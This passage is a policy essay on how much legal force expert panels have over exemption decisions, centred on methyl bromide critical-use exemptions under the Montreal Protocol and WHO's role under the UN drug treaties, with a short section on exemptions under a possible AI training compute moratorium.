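# Binding and Advisory Expert Findings in Decisions on International Exemptions

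## How exemption decisions are divided between experts and governments

Many treaties that ban something also allow exemptions. An exemption is permission to do, within stated limits, what an international rule otherwise forbids, such as treating a field with a banned pesticide or competing in a sport while taking a prohibited medicine. Usually a panel of experts assesses each request and a body of government representatives makes the formal decision. The experts' authority varies greatly. Under some treaties, governments may disregard the experts' findings, while under others they may weigh costs and politics but not dispute the science. In a few arrangements, governments do not vote.

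### One request and its parts

Early in 2024, Canada asked to use 2.850 tonnes of methyl bromide the following year at a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. Growers put this toxic gas into soil before planting to kill pests and disease, but it damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, bans it for most purposes. Under the treaty's *Article 2H*, as published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), developed countries had to end production and consumption from 2005, except for amounts that the treaty's member states, its parties, permit for uses they agree are critical. For 2005, governments filed more than 140 requests for critical uses, totalling about 18,700 tonnes. By 2024 Canada's was the only request left, according to UNEP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

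In UNEP's *Decision IX/6*, the parties to the Montreal Protocol set the criteria for critical uses of methyl bromide in 1997, before experts had reviewed any requests. A use counts as critical only if the requesting government determines that losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption. The government must also determine that the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits the crop and the circumstances. Further conditions concern emissions, existing stocks and efforts to find substitutes. The parties asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to review requests against all of these criteria except market disruption, which they left to the requesting government.

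Canada's request was 26 per cent smaller than the 3.857 tonnes the parties had allowed it for 2024. The island has sandy soil and gets its drinking water from the ground, so the provincial government forbids the main alternative fumigants. Canada also said that the remaining option, growing the plants indoors without soil, would be costly and difficult to scale up. It promised not to request an exemption for 2026.

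The panel's Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee assessed Canada's request. Its members met in Ho Chi Minh City in March 2024, considered Canada's answers to their questions and reached a consensus. In May they published an interim recommendation that Canada receive the full 2.850 tonnes. The parties made the decision in Bangkok on 1 November, permitting Canada that amount less any stocks it already held, of which it had reported none.

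### Findings, recommendations and decisions

An expert panel assesses requests against set criteria, and its members are chosen for their technical knowledge. A political body is made up of government representatives and takes the formal decision; in Canada's case this was the Meeting of the Parties. A finding is a panel's statement of fact or prediction. A recommendation is a panel's statement of what the political body should decide, and it adds a judgement to the findings. A decision is the political body's act that changes what the applicant may lawfully do. Without a decision, even a unanimous recommendation from the committee would not have given Canada the right to buy any of the gas.

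The committee recommended allowing the full 2.850 tonnes even though it found that soilless production "is a suitable alternative for this nomination". Its recommendation therefore did not rest on a finding that no workable substitute existed.

The two statements are compatible, but only given a judgement about time. A technique may work well in general while one grower still lacks the greenhouses needed to use it. According to Canada's figures, the grower could recover the capital cost by 2031. Under UNEP's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*, the committee may recommend an exemption for the period users need to adopt an alternative, provided it explains how it calculated that period. Similar reasoning probably led to the Canadian recommendation, although the committee stated only that this was the last step in Canada's phase-out and that no further request would follow.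 Soil science cannot determine how long a nursery should have to convert or how much ozone-depleting gas is tolerable in the meantime, so another panel could have accepted all the committee's findings and still recommended one tonne or none.

Suppose a rule had bound the parties to "the experts' view" in this case. If the rule had covered only the finding that a suitable alternative exists, Canada's request would have failed on a strict reading of the criteria. (Canada could have replied that an alternative still under construction is not yet "available to the user", and might have won the point.) If the rule had covered the recommendation, the request would have succeeded. Anyone who proposes to make expert advice binding therefore has to specify which of the experts' statements the rule covers.

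Another complication is that an expert finding can depend on a government decision, as the committee's treatment of chloropicrin, a rival fumigant, shows. Canadian growers elsewhere use it, but the island's government does not allow it on its own for fear of contaminating groundwater. The committee pointed to a survey that had found no trace of it in water at three sites on the island, even though the nursery's existing methyl bromide mixture contains it. From this the committee concluded that chloropicrin could replace methyl bromide if the province authorised it. Chemists can judge whether the replacement would work, but the provincial government must decide whether to authorise it. Many expert findings are conditional in this way, and a rule that made them binding would still leave the condition for governments to decide.

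A political body's decision is an override if it grants an exemption the panel advised against, refuses one the panel supported, or changes the amount or conditions the panel recommended. There was no override in Canada's case.

### Degrees of force

Treaties and similar rules give expert advice at least seven degrees of legal force. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with a test for each.

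| Degree of force | Test |
|---|---|
| Advice that governments may ignore | A decision is valid even if nobody asked the panel or read its answer. |
| Advice that governments must seek first | A decision taken without the advice is defective. A decision taken against it is valid. |
| Advice with a duty to give reasons | A decision against the advice is valid only if the political body explains why it departed from it. |
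| Recommendation to accept or reject | The political body may adopt the recommendation or refuse it. It may not write different terms of its own. |
| Determinative finding | The political body may not contradict the panel on the science. It may still decide either way on other grounds. |
| Default-binding finding | The finding takes effect unless the political body rejects it by a set majority or by consensus. |
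| Binding finding | The finding fixes the outcome, and only other experts or judges may review it. |

An advisory finding is one that the political body may lawfully disregard, even if it had to ask for the finding or must explain its decision afterwards.

Governments may ignore some of the methyl bromide committee's advice, such as its suggestion, repeated in 2024, that they report all their stocks of the gas. The committee suspects that countries hold about 1,000 tonnes that no rule obliges them to report, about 350 times what Canada asked for.

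The same committee has a somewhat stronger position on exemptions, because the parties receive its review before they decide. UNEP's *Decision IX/7*, by contrast, lets a government use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency once it has notified the treaty's secretariat, and the experts evaluate the use afterwards. Their assessment can shape guidance for future emergencies, but it comes too late to stop the fumigation. Even in the ordinary procedure, the duty to consult is fairly weak. The parties created it through their own decision, and Article 2H, which lets them permit critical uses, does not mention a panel. Presumably they could change the arrangement by another decision.

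Under the European Union's 2003 regulation on genetically modified food, the European Commission must explain the differences when its draft decision on a product departs from the opinion of the European Food Safety Authority. Under the ozone procedures, the expert committee on methyl bromide must justify any cut or refusal it proposes, with citations, and identify places where the alternative works in similar circumstances. The procedures do not require parties to give reasons when they depart from the committee's advice.

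The two main United Nations drug treaties illustrate the next two degrees in their rules for medicines that contain a controlled drug but are exempt from some controls. Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of governments, may relax the controls on such a medicine only as the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends. On the usual reading, the Commission can accept or reject the recommendation but cannot adopt a compromise.

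The United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) has a different rule for ending an exemption that a country has granted to a medicine. WHO assesses whether the medicine carries more than a negligible risk of abuse and whether a user could readily extract a harmful quantity of the drug from it. Its assessment is "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but the Commission also considers economic, social, legal and administrative factors. The Commission could therefore accept that people abuse the medicine and still leave the exemption in place, for example because stricter control would keep the medicine from patients who need it. It could not keep the exemption because it thought WHO had misjudged the pharmacology.

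Under a default-binding rule, the experts' recommendation stands unless governments vote to overturn it. Deep-seabed mining has such a rule under the Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), whose mining regime governments revised in the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994). When a technical commission recommends approval of a plan to explore or mine, the plan is approved unless a council of governments rejects it by a special majority. The rule covers only recommendations to approve, since the council may still approve a plan that the commission advised it to refuse. It therefore favours the applicant. For an activity that might do great harm, a drafter could want the reverse, with the experts' refusal standing unless governments overturn it.

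Sport gives experts the most authority over exemptions, and no political body votes on them. A committee of physicians decides whether an athlete may take a prohibited medicine, and an athlete who disagrees can appeal to other experts or to arbitrators.

The table's order is only approximate in the middle. An accept-or-reject rule prevents governments from changing the terms of the outcome but lets them dispute the science, whereas a determinative finding settles the science but leaves the outcome to them. Which constrains a government more depends on its aim. A government that wants to grant half the amount requested is blocked by the accept-or-reject rule, while one that wants to refuse and blame the evidence is blocked by the determinative finding. A treaty can also give expert findings different degrees of force on different questions within one request, as the ozone parties did when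 they kept the panel from assessing market disruption.

### Legal force and influence

All of these tests concern what a political body may lawfully do, not how much the experts influence what it actually does. A panel influences a decision if the decision would have been different had the panel found otherwise. Advice that governments are free to reject but always follow may have more influence than a binding finding on a trivial point, such as whether an application form is complete.

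The ozone parties seem to want the committee to have more influence than its legal position gives it. UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8*, which granted Canada's request, describes the committee's reports as science-based, independent and robust, and urges all parties to "strive to respect the results of that work". A government that ignored this would break no rule. The request went through with very little discussion. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2024), the co-chair introduced it on the Monday, Canada spoke about its plans to stop using the gas, and the parties adopted the decision on the Friday. Delegates spent the week in 15 contact and informal groups on other business.

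This is still weak evidence of influence. Canada wanted 2.85 tonnes, the committee recommended it, and no government is on record as wanting anything else, so the outcome doesn't show whose preference decided it. Cases in which the panel and an applicant wanted different things are far more informative. Even a long run of agreement must be interpreted carefully, because applicants can adjust their requests before the panel sees them. Canada planned to apply 20 grams of methyl bromide per square metre under gas-tight plastic film, which matches the committee's standard presumption for certified nursery plants. A government that knows the standard can reduce its request to meet it, leaving the panel nothing to cut. Comparing only the amounts requested and granted would then suggest that the panel approves every request, even though its main effect came before the request was submitted.

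Governments also influence the experts. The committee must submit its standard presumptions to the parties for approval each year, so it assesses Canada's request using presumptions that Canada and the other parties have accepted. Governments can defer to experts on individual requests while keeping firm control of the rules the experts apply.

### The question for an AI training moratorium

The same division of labour would arise under a training moratorium, a proposed international ban on training artificial intelligence (AI) models above a set amount of computation. In training, computers run a model over a large body of data and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. The usual measure of the size of a training run is FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which is a count of the arithmetic steps the run takes. A common estimate for language models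 is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out the adjustments. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Lawmakers already use counts of training compute for purposes milder than a ban. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to face additional duties, but the threshold does not prohibit training larger models. As of December 2026, no international training moratorium is in force.

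If governments adopted a FLOP limit on training runs, they would soon face requests for exemptions. FLOP measures a run's size, not its danger, so a fixed limit would block some runs that most people would want to allow, perhaps one that trains a model for medical research. Each request would need criteria, an assessment and a decision, much as Canada's did. The experts would have to predict how a model would behave before anyone had trained it, whereas the methyl bromide committee could draw on years of field trials. Governments might also have much more at stake than a strawberry nursery.

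The drafters of a moratorium would have to decide how binding each kind of expert statement should be. They could copy the parties to the ozone treaty, who hear the expert panel but make the decision themselves, or the sports authorities, who leave it to physicians, or choose something in between. The right choice, including whether expert findings should bind governments on refusals as well as approvals, depends on how the existing arrangements have worked and on how much experts can know about a training run in advance.

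## Advisory findings: methyl bromide under the Montreal Protocol

From 2003, governments asked the parties to the Montreal Protocol for hundreds of critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide. Canada's request for 2025 caused no argument, but some earlier ones did. The most disputed came from the United States, which at first requested more of the gas than all other developed countries combined. In 2006 the parties allowed American users 23 per cent more for 2008 than the experts had recommended. Even so, requests fell almost to nothing over the next two decades.

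### How a request becomes an exemption

A request starts with users of methyl bromide. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invites applications from them every year, according to its *Critical Use Exemption Information*. The government then sends the treaty's secretariat a nomination, or formal request, which must show that each use meets the criteria of Decision IX/6. Most disputes have concerned two of these criteria: that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative, and that existing stocks cannot supply the gas they need.

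The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee (MBTOC) reviews the nominations, and its parent body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), publishes the results. In 2006, 14 parties submitted 90 nominations, according to TEAP's *Evaluations of 2006 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Matters* (2006). One subcommittee drafted assessments of soil uses and another dealt with stored food and buildings. The full committee then considered the drafts. Members had to declare any part in preparing a nomination, and some withdrew from particular assessments or gave only technical advice. The committee can put questions to a government, and a government can ask for a meeting, as the United States did that year.

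For each nomination, the committee may recommend the full amount or a reduced amount, decline to recommend any, or report that it is unable to assess the request. It usually reduces an amount because an alternative could replace part of the use or because the planned dose is higher than necessary. It reports that it is unable to assess a request when it wants more information, as it did when Australia asked for 9.2 tonnes to fumigate packaged rice in 2008. The committee suspected that insects were getting in after packing, possibly because the company punched holes in its packets, and asked why the company did not use insect-proof packaging instead.

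The committee issues an interim report in about May. Governments discuss it at a mid-year working group and can send in new evidence before the committee completes its final report. In May 2006 the committee placed 36 nominations in the "unable to assess" category, and by September only the Australian rice request was left there. At their annual meeting, usually late in the year, the parties set an amount for each use and a ceiling on new production and imports. If the ceiling is lower than the total for all uses, the country must make up the difference from stocks. The national government then licenses the gas to users, and it may license less than the parties have allowed.

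### Assumptions that governments approve

Much of the committee's work is arithmetic, based on what it calls standard presumptions about good practice. Suppose a government wants to treat 100 hectares of open field against soil-borne disease at a common dose of 26.8 grams of methyl bromide per square metre, or 26.8 tonnes in total. Under the 2006 presumptions, growers should treat only the strips where the crop will stand, which the committee took to be 67 per cent of the field unless the government specified otherwise. They should also cover the soil with gas-tight film, which reduces the necessary dose to 15 grams per square metre. The committee would therefore recommend about 10 tonnes, before considering whether an alternative could replace the gas altogether.

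A government could avoid these reductions by showing that its circumstances or laws required something else. California, for example, did not allow the gas-tight film because officials feared that workers would breathe in the gas when they removed the film.

UNEP notes that the parties must approve any change to a presumption, and such a change can have a large effect. By 2006, field trials had shown that 10 grams per square metre under gas-tight film was enough in many situations. At that dose, the 100-hectare field would need 6.7 tonnes, a third less than under the existing presumption. The committee reported that its standard doses generally exceeded what growers needed, but its members could not agree on lower ones and kept the old figures. A proposal for lower doses therefore needs agreement first from the committee's members and then from the governments whose growers would receive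 less gas.

### The dispute of 2003 and 2004

The first nominations arrived early in 2003, and many were poor. According to TEAP's *Critical Use Nominations* (2004), some covered a wide range of crops in one submission, and others did not specify where or why growers needed the gas, or gave no data to support their reasons. In October the committee placed a large share of the nominations, including about two-thirds of the American tonnage, in a provisional category called "noted".

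The parties met in Nairobi that November and could not agree. The United States had asked for 9,921 tonnes for 2005 and wanted multi-year exemptions, arguing that its growers had no economically feasible alternatives. The European Community wanted annual reviews and amounts that shrank each year. The parties told the committee to replace "noted" with a definite answer and called an extraordinary meeting, the first in the treaty's history.

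In February 2004 the committee met for three days in Long Beach, California, and recommended 8,275 of the 10,514 tonnes in the "noted" category. Together with the uses it had already recommended, this brought the recommended total for the United States to 8,942 tonnes, or 90 per cent of the country's request.

The extraordinary meeting took place in Montreal in March. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)* (2004) reports that the parties accepted the recommended amounts and changed only Spain's. The level it lists for Italy, 2,133 tonnes, is also higher than TEAP's figure of 1,877, but it gives no reason for the difference. A "double cap" made agreement possible by setting one limit on use and a lower one, 30 per cent of a country's 1991 level, on new production and imports. American users could have the full 8,942 tonnes,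 but only 7,659 tonnes could be new, and the remaining 1,283 tonnes had to come from stocks. The parties were therefore stricter in one respect than their advisers, whose recommendations had not limited new production in this way.

Campaigners were pleased at first, and Pesticide Action Network's *Methyl Bromide in Montreal* described the outcome as a rebuff to American demands. In November, however, the parties met again in Prague and raised the American exemption for 2005 to 37 per cent of the 1991 level, which the group complained about in *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004). The final exemption was 9,553 tonnes.

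The parties also used the Montreal meeting to tighten their control of the experts. In February, TEAP had proposed a test of economic feasibility. The treaty's fund for developing countries was paying an average of US$24,000 to eliminate each tonne of methyl bromide, weighted by its power to destroy ozone, and TEAP thought this was a reasonable measure of what farmers in rich countries could afford. The parties instead told TEAP to assess feasibility using the nominating government's own methodology. The United States, speaking for itself and eight other countries, added that the experts must not apply standards the parties had not approved.

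A group of 24 governments, half of them from developing countries, then reviewed how the committee worked, including its membership, its conflict-of-interest rules and the reasons it gave. Under the procedures the parties adopted that November, the government making the request still bore the burden of proof, but the committee had to justify every cut or refusal and explain how it had dealt with any economic argument the government had made. These requirements are reasonable for an expert body, but they make a cut more work than an approval, which matters when a few dozen people have 90 nominations to assess.

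### Did the experts bend?

TEAP acknowledged that in its first round it had given nominations "the benefit of the doubt" and recommended exemptions more liberally than it planned to do in future. When the committee could not verify a claim from its own knowledge, it deferred to the nominating government. TEAP regretted that this might seem unfair to the countries that had worked hardest to keep their requests small, since others would receive exemptions for the same uses.

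In that round, the committee recommended 90 per cent of the tonnage the United States had requested, but only about 72 per cent of the tonnage other countries had requested, excluding requests that those countries withdrew or that the committee could not assess. The difference might reflect pressure, or the United States might have prepared a better case because it had more officials and researchers to draw on. Other governments also made some of the reductions themselves.

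At the Montreal meeting, the California Strawberry Commission, a growers' group, asked the parties to adjust its proposed exemption, and the committee suggested a flexible approach that would have allowed this. The European Community objected. The committee later said it had been misunderstood and had not suggested any adjustment. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin wrote that confusion over such contacts was on delegates' minds, and warned that governments might move the political argument into the committee to influence its recommendations.

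If the committee did yield to pressure in 2004, it was stricter two years later, when it recommended 68 per cent of the American request for 2008. It reported that its reading of the criteria had become "firmer" as more information about alternatives became available. This fits the view that its early generosity came mainly from ignorance. If it had simply been giving way to the largest applicant, it would hardly have cut the American request by a third while the United States was still objecting. The experts probably resolved real doubts in favour of governments, at a time when there were many doubts and refusing requests was politically difficult. No public evidence shows that anyone instructed them to do so.

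National loyalties may still have influenced some members. In 2006 the committee reached consensus on all but four of the 90 nominations, and all four were American nominations for tomatoes, peppers, aubergines and strawberries from the south-east. Four of the 31 members present dissented. TEAP disclosed that the dissenters came from one country, which it did not identify, and agreed "with reservation" to their request for anonymity. In almost 20 years TEAP and its committees had published fewer than five minority statements, and the dissenters' statement was the third about methyl bromide.

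### The American exemption for 2008

For 2008 the United States nominated 6,415 tonnes and the committee recommended 4,339. In *Decision XVIII/13*, adopted in New Delhi in November 2006, the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol approved amounts for American uses that add up to 5,356 tonnes. The parties thus restored 1,017 of the 2,076 tonnes the committee had cut, or about half.

An override like this one does not show up in a comparison of requests and approvals alone, because the parties still cut the American request by more than a thousand tonnes.

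Much of the argument concerned how quickly growers could change their methods. On the four disputed crops, the committee's majority assumed that a quarter of methyl bromide use could move to alternatives in 2008. It based this on Spain, Italy and Australia, where industries that had relied heavily on the gas had replaced almost all of it within three or four years. The dissenting members replied that those countries had forced growers to switch quickly by restricting supply, so their experience did not show that growers had found the alternatives commercially acceptable. They thought the committee should have accepted the American government's timetable unless it had evidence that applied to American conditions.

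The American delegation made much the same case in New Delhi, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 18* (2006). It accused the committee of exceeding its mandate by substituting its judgement for the nominating governments', and of applying the 25 per cent rate uniformly. It also questioned the doses the committee had assumed and how the committee had decided that alternatives were economically feasible.

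The dissenters' objection has some force. The standard presumptions did not include the rate of change, and TEAP complained that the parties had given it little guidance on the matter. American rules also restricted one of the main alternative fumigants. But the dissenters' point about regulation supports the majority just as much. If Spanish and Italian growers could manage with far less methyl bromide once their governments restricted it, then the alternatives were workable, and American growers lacked a reason to adopt them. Whether that counts as having "no feasible alternative" depends on whether "feasible" means possible at a tolerable cost or attractive enough to adopt voluntarily, which Decision IX/6 does not specify.

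The United States had a weaker case on stocks. Under Decision IX/6, countries may produce or import methyl bromide for a critical use only if existing stocks cannot supply it. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004 and 9,974 tonnes in 2005. The 2005 figure was more than twice what the committee recommended for 2008. The committee did not deduct any of these stocks from its recommendation and left the question to the parties. Read strictly, the criteria may therefore have allowed less new production than even the committee recommended.

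The American government replied that it already took stocks into account when it allocated methyl bromide domestically. It argued that companies needed reserves to keep distribution running smoothly, supply export customers and cover a disaster or factory failure. It also pointed out that the parties had let makers of medical inhalers keep a year's supply of ozone-depleting propellant. Switzerland rejected the comparison because inhalers need pharmaceutical-grade propellant, whereas all users of methyl bromide can draw on the same stocks. The European Union proposed that no country should hold stocks larger than a quarter of its exemption. The parties adopted no limit but asked TEAP to publish each applicant's stocks every year.

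The parties set a ceiling of 4,595 tonnes on new American production and imports, so at least 761 tonnes had to come from stocks. The ceiling alone was about 6 per cent higher than the committee's recommendation for all American uses. The EPA then set tighter limits than the parties required, allowing 4,813.5 tonnes for 2008, according to PCT's *EPA Authorizes Critical Uses of Methyl Bromide for 2008*. Only 3,083.8 tonnes of this could be new, and the other 1,729.7 tonnes had to come from stocks, according to AgroPages' *US finalises fumigant figures* (2008). American users could still obtain 11 per cent more than the committee had advised, but manufacturers and importers could supply much less new gas than the parties had permitted. The override probably did less harm to the ozone layer than the headline figure suggests, although gas from stocks does the same damage once it escapes.

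### Who gained by objecting

In New Delhi, Australia, Israel, New Zealand and the United States all challenged the committee's recommendations, and each received more than the committee had advised for at least some uses. The reasons for the increases included technical errors in the committee's work, new information and bargaining. Some delegations argued that the committee was only advisory and that parties could question its conclusions, while others held that the parties were in no position to do so.

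The table compares the tonnes requested, recommended and authorised for selected countries and years, using figures from TEAP, UNEP, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin and Decision XVIII/13. For 2005, it gives the exemptions the parties agreed in March 2004, before they raised the American total.

| Country and year of use | Nominated | Recommended | Authorised | Authorised compared with recommended |
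|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2005 | 1,159 | 781 | 1,059 | 36% more |
| United States, 2005 | 9,921 | 8,942 | 8,942 | same |
| European Community, 2007 | 1,240 | 689 | 689 | same |
| Israel, 2007 | 1,237 | 933 | 967 | 4% more |
| New Zealand, 2007 | 32.6 | 6.2 | 18.2 | almost three times as much |
| Australia, 2008 | 51.1 | 39.3 | 46.7 | 19% more |
| Japan, 2008 | 590 | 444 | 444 | same |
| United States, 2008 | 6,415 | 4,339 | 5,356 | 23% more |
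| South Africa, 2023 | 20 | 19 (interim) | 19 | same |
| Canada, 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 2.85 | same |

The European Community accepted a 44 per cent cut for 2007, arguing that following the committee's recommendation sent an important signal to developing countries, which had until 2015 to stop using the gas. Its growers received what the committee had recommended, while countries that objected did better. When advice is not binding, a government that follows it on principle can put its own farmers at a disadvantage to those in countries that do not. In 2004, TEAP had worried that its own leniency was causing the same problem.

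Australia's extra amount was for the packaged rice that the committee had been unable to assess. The parties allowed 7.4 tonnes immediately and made the last 1.8 tonnes conditional on a favourable recommendation from TEAP the following year. Australia's authorised total for 2008 later rose by 1.8 tonnes. The parties had made the experts' approval a legal requirement for those 1.8 tonnes, in a decision that applied to one use in one country.

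The more recent rows are less informative because the requests were for only a few tonnes, and governments had little reason to fight over them. In TEAP's *Evaluation of 2022 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2022), the committee's interim recommendation for South Africa was one tonne below the request, and the parties authorised the lower figure. In the same interim report, the committee could not assess requests from Australia and Canada without more information.

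### The long fall in requests

The phase-out continued despite the overrides. Developed countries' nominations fell from about 18,700 tonnes for 2005 to 8,298 for 2008, 2,928 for 2011 and 484 for 2014. The last American exemption was for 235 tonnes in 2016; the United States asked for 3.2 tonnes for 2017 and received none. Developing countries could apply from 2015, when their own ban took effect. They asked for 505 tonnes that year and received 333, and the last exemption any of them received was South Africa's, for 19 tonnes in 2023. That left only Canada with critical-use exemptions, and if it kept its promise to make no request for 2026, that year is the first since 2005 in which no developed country has had one.

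The parties authorised 4,262 tonnes for the United States for 2009, slightly less than the 4,339 tonnes the committee had recommended for 2008. Overriding the 2008 recommendation therefore gave American growers about one more year before a cut to roughly that level.

The decline also went faster than the experts had expected. In 2006 TEAP estimated that the United States would need about 4,339 tonnes a year through 2010 and Israel 1,050. For 2010 the parties authorised about 3,235 tonnes for the United States and 291 for Israel. TEAP had based its estimates largely on national plans that offered few firm figures, so it would be unfair to treat them as confident forecasts. Still, the experts were much less successful at predicting how quickly growers would give up methyl bromide than at judging whether a fumigant would work in a given soil.

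It is hard to establish how much of the fall is due to the committee. Its annual reviews required governments to justify every tonne afresh, and a government that expected a cut had a reason to ask for less. New fumigants, stricter national rules and growers' own experience would have reduced demand in any case. Some of the apparent progress may also be illusory, because UNEP warns that users could draw on old stocks while their governments asked for less. The phase-out was almost complete even though the findings were advisory and occasionally overridden, but the record is not enough to determine whether binding findings would have achieved the same result sooner.

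### Inhalers: the same experts, little argument

TEAP also advises on exemptions for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used as refrigerants and propellants. Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming most CFCs by 1996, except for "essential uses". Under a test the parties adopted in 1992, a use is essential if it has no feasible substitute and is either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. By 2006 the main remaining use was in asthma inhalers.

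At the New Delhi meeting, where the parties argued about methyl bromide until the last day, they authorised 535 tonnes of CFCs for inhalers in the European Community for 2007 and 385 tonnes for the United States for 2008, as TEAP had recommended. The American delegation said the wording that tied the amounts to TEAP's advice came from agreements at earlier meetings, so deference to TEAP seems to have been routine. Russia asked for CFC-113 for its aerospace industry for 2007 to 2010, too late for a full review. TEAP suggested that the parties might grant one year and have the experts examine the rest, and the parties did so, allowing 150 tonnes for 2007.

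The advice had the same legal force in both cases, and the parent panel and most of the delegates were also the same. The law alone therefore cannot explain why governments disputed one set of recommendations and accepted the other. The comparison is limited, however, because TEAP had recommended that the parties approve the inhaler requests, so the applicants had little to complain about. A better test would be a case in which TEAP recommended a large cut to an inhaler request and a powerful government opposed the cut.

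### Why methyl bromide was different

The sociologists E. Melanie DuPuis and Brian Gareau, in *Neoliberal Knowledge* (2008), attribute the trouble over methyl bromide to a decline of technocracy, or rule by technical experts. They argue that governments treated expert judgements about feasibility as authoritative when phasing out CFCs. By the time governments turned to methyl bromide, in this account, the more market-minded ones, led by the United States, gave more weight to particular producers' losses, and growers' claims about their own costs competed with the experts' findings.

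Parts of the record fit this well. From the start, the parties had left it to the applicant's government to judge market disruption, and in 2004 they rejected TEAP's measure of economic feasibility and let each applicant use its own methodology. The American complaint in 2006 was essentially that experts should defer to governments about what growers could afford.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's analysis of the 2004 meeting offers a rival explanation, contrasting the chemical industry with a farm sector that is "more diffuse" and "often more vocal". The few large companies that made CFCs could profit by selling the substitutes. Thousands of growers used methyl bromide on different soils and against different pests, so each could argue that an alternative that worked elsewhere would fail on their land. Committees have difficulty refuting such claims, which politicians can easily support.

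The inhaler decisions favour this second explanation, because governments that had lost respect for expertise in general should also have been quarrelling over CFCs in 2006. But the explanation does not show why the European Community, with its many Spanish and Italian growers, accepted a 44 per cent cut in the same year that the United States fought one of 32 per cent. European regulators had already begun licensing less methyl bromide than the parties allowed, so further cuts threatened them less. The farm sector's character probably explains why the committee's advice met resistance at all. Whether a government took that resistance to the Meeting of the Parties depended more on what it was willing to demand of its own growers, and on this point DuPuis and Gareau seem right to emphasise American policy.

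## Findings that settle only the scientific question: WHO and the drug treaties

Under the two main United Nations drug treaties, governments decide how strictly all countries must control a substance, and therefore how freely doctors and researchers may use it. Such a decision is much like an exemption, except that it applies to a substance everywhere rather than to one applicant's request. Governments could challenge anything the experts told them about methyl bromide, but the 1971 drug treaty leaves them less to dispute because WHO's medical and scientific findings are final.

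The older treaty, the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961, amended 1972), limits drugs to medical and scientific purposes and sorts them into four schedules. Schedule I carries the standard controls, and Schedule II omits some of those on retail trade. Schedule III comes closest to an exemption, freeing medicines from most of the rules on import and export licences if they carry no risk of abuse and the controlled drug cannot readily be recovered from them. Schedule IV is for Schedule I drugs with particularly dangerous properties. Countries must add any special controls they think such a drug needs, and must ban it outside medical and scientific research if they judge that a ban would best protect public health.

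The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, which covers drugs such as amphetamines and LSD, has its own four schedules, ranging from Schedule I, the strictest, to Schedule IV, the lightest.

Sorting drugs into tiers began as a trade compromise. Gimenez Corte (2010), in *The Forms of International Institutional Law*, traces it to a treaty that governments negotiated in 1931, during the Depression. Germany, the main producer of codeine, argued that strict controls would make the drug harder and more expensive to export, so the negotiators put it in a second group with lighter rules. Commercial interests have therefore shaped these decisions from the start, which may be one reason governments never left them entirely to doctors.

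### Who assesses and who decides

WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence (ECDD) assesses the substances. Its members are independent experts who examine a drug's pharmacology and toxicology, how widely people use it, whether it causes dependence and whether it has value as a treatment (WHO, 2026). WHO sends the committee's recommendations to the UN Secretary-General, who passes them to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs (CND). The UN's Economic and Social Council elects the Commission's 53 member governments, according to UNODC, the UN drugs office. A government can also start the process by notifying the Secretary-General that a schedule needs changing.

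The Commission's decisions bind every country that has joined the relevant treaty, so a vote in Vienna can oblige a country to change its laws even if it opposed the decision. Gimenez Corte points out that states have rarely given an international body this kind of power over them.

Experts and governments can agree easily when a drug is dangerous and has no medical use. In March 2026 WHO recommended controls on two synthetic opioids that had killed users and on a synthetic cannabinoid that had poisoned many people. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the meeting, no country voted against any of the three recommendations, and only one country abstained on one of them. Disagreement is more likely when WHO proposes to relax controls, or when a drug is both a medicine and a popular intoxicant.

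### Two treaties, two rules

Article 3 of the 1961 Convention makes WHO's view a condition of any change to the schedules. If WHO finds that a substance is open to similar abuse and has similar ill effects to drugs already listed, or can be converted into one of them, the Commission "may, in accordance with the recommendation" of WHO, add it to Schedule I or II. The same phrase governs removals and transfers between schedules. The word "may" allows the Commission to refuse, but "in accordance with" implies that if it acts, it must do what WHO recommended.

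The article does not expressly forbid the Commission to amend a WHO recommendation, but its wording supports the usual view that the Commission cannot. It lets the Economic and Social Council "confirm, alter or reverse" the Commission's decisions on review, but gives the Commission no comparable power to alter what WHO has proposed. Governments on the Council might therefore be able to write a compromise that governments on the Commission cannot.

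Unlike the older treaty, Article 2 of the 1971 Convention separates WHO's assessment of a drug from its recommendations on control measures. The assessment covers the likelihood of abuse, the seriousness of the resulting problem and the drug's usefulness in medicine. WHO sends the assessment and the recommendations to the Commission, and only the assessment is determinative. The Commission must take the whole communication into account, but the text lets it choose any of the four schedules.

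Suppose WHO finds that a new stimulant is moderately addictive and useful for treating a sleep disorder, and recommends Schedule III of the 1971 treaty. The Commission could put the drug in the stricter Schedule II because smugglers have begun to trade in it, but not because it thinks WHO underestimated how addictive the drug is. Under the 1961 treaty, the Commission could reject a recommendation for either reason, but it could not choose a different schedule.

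| | 1961 Convention | 1971 Convention |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's scientific findings | The Commission needs them before it can add a drug, but the text does not make them final | Determinative |
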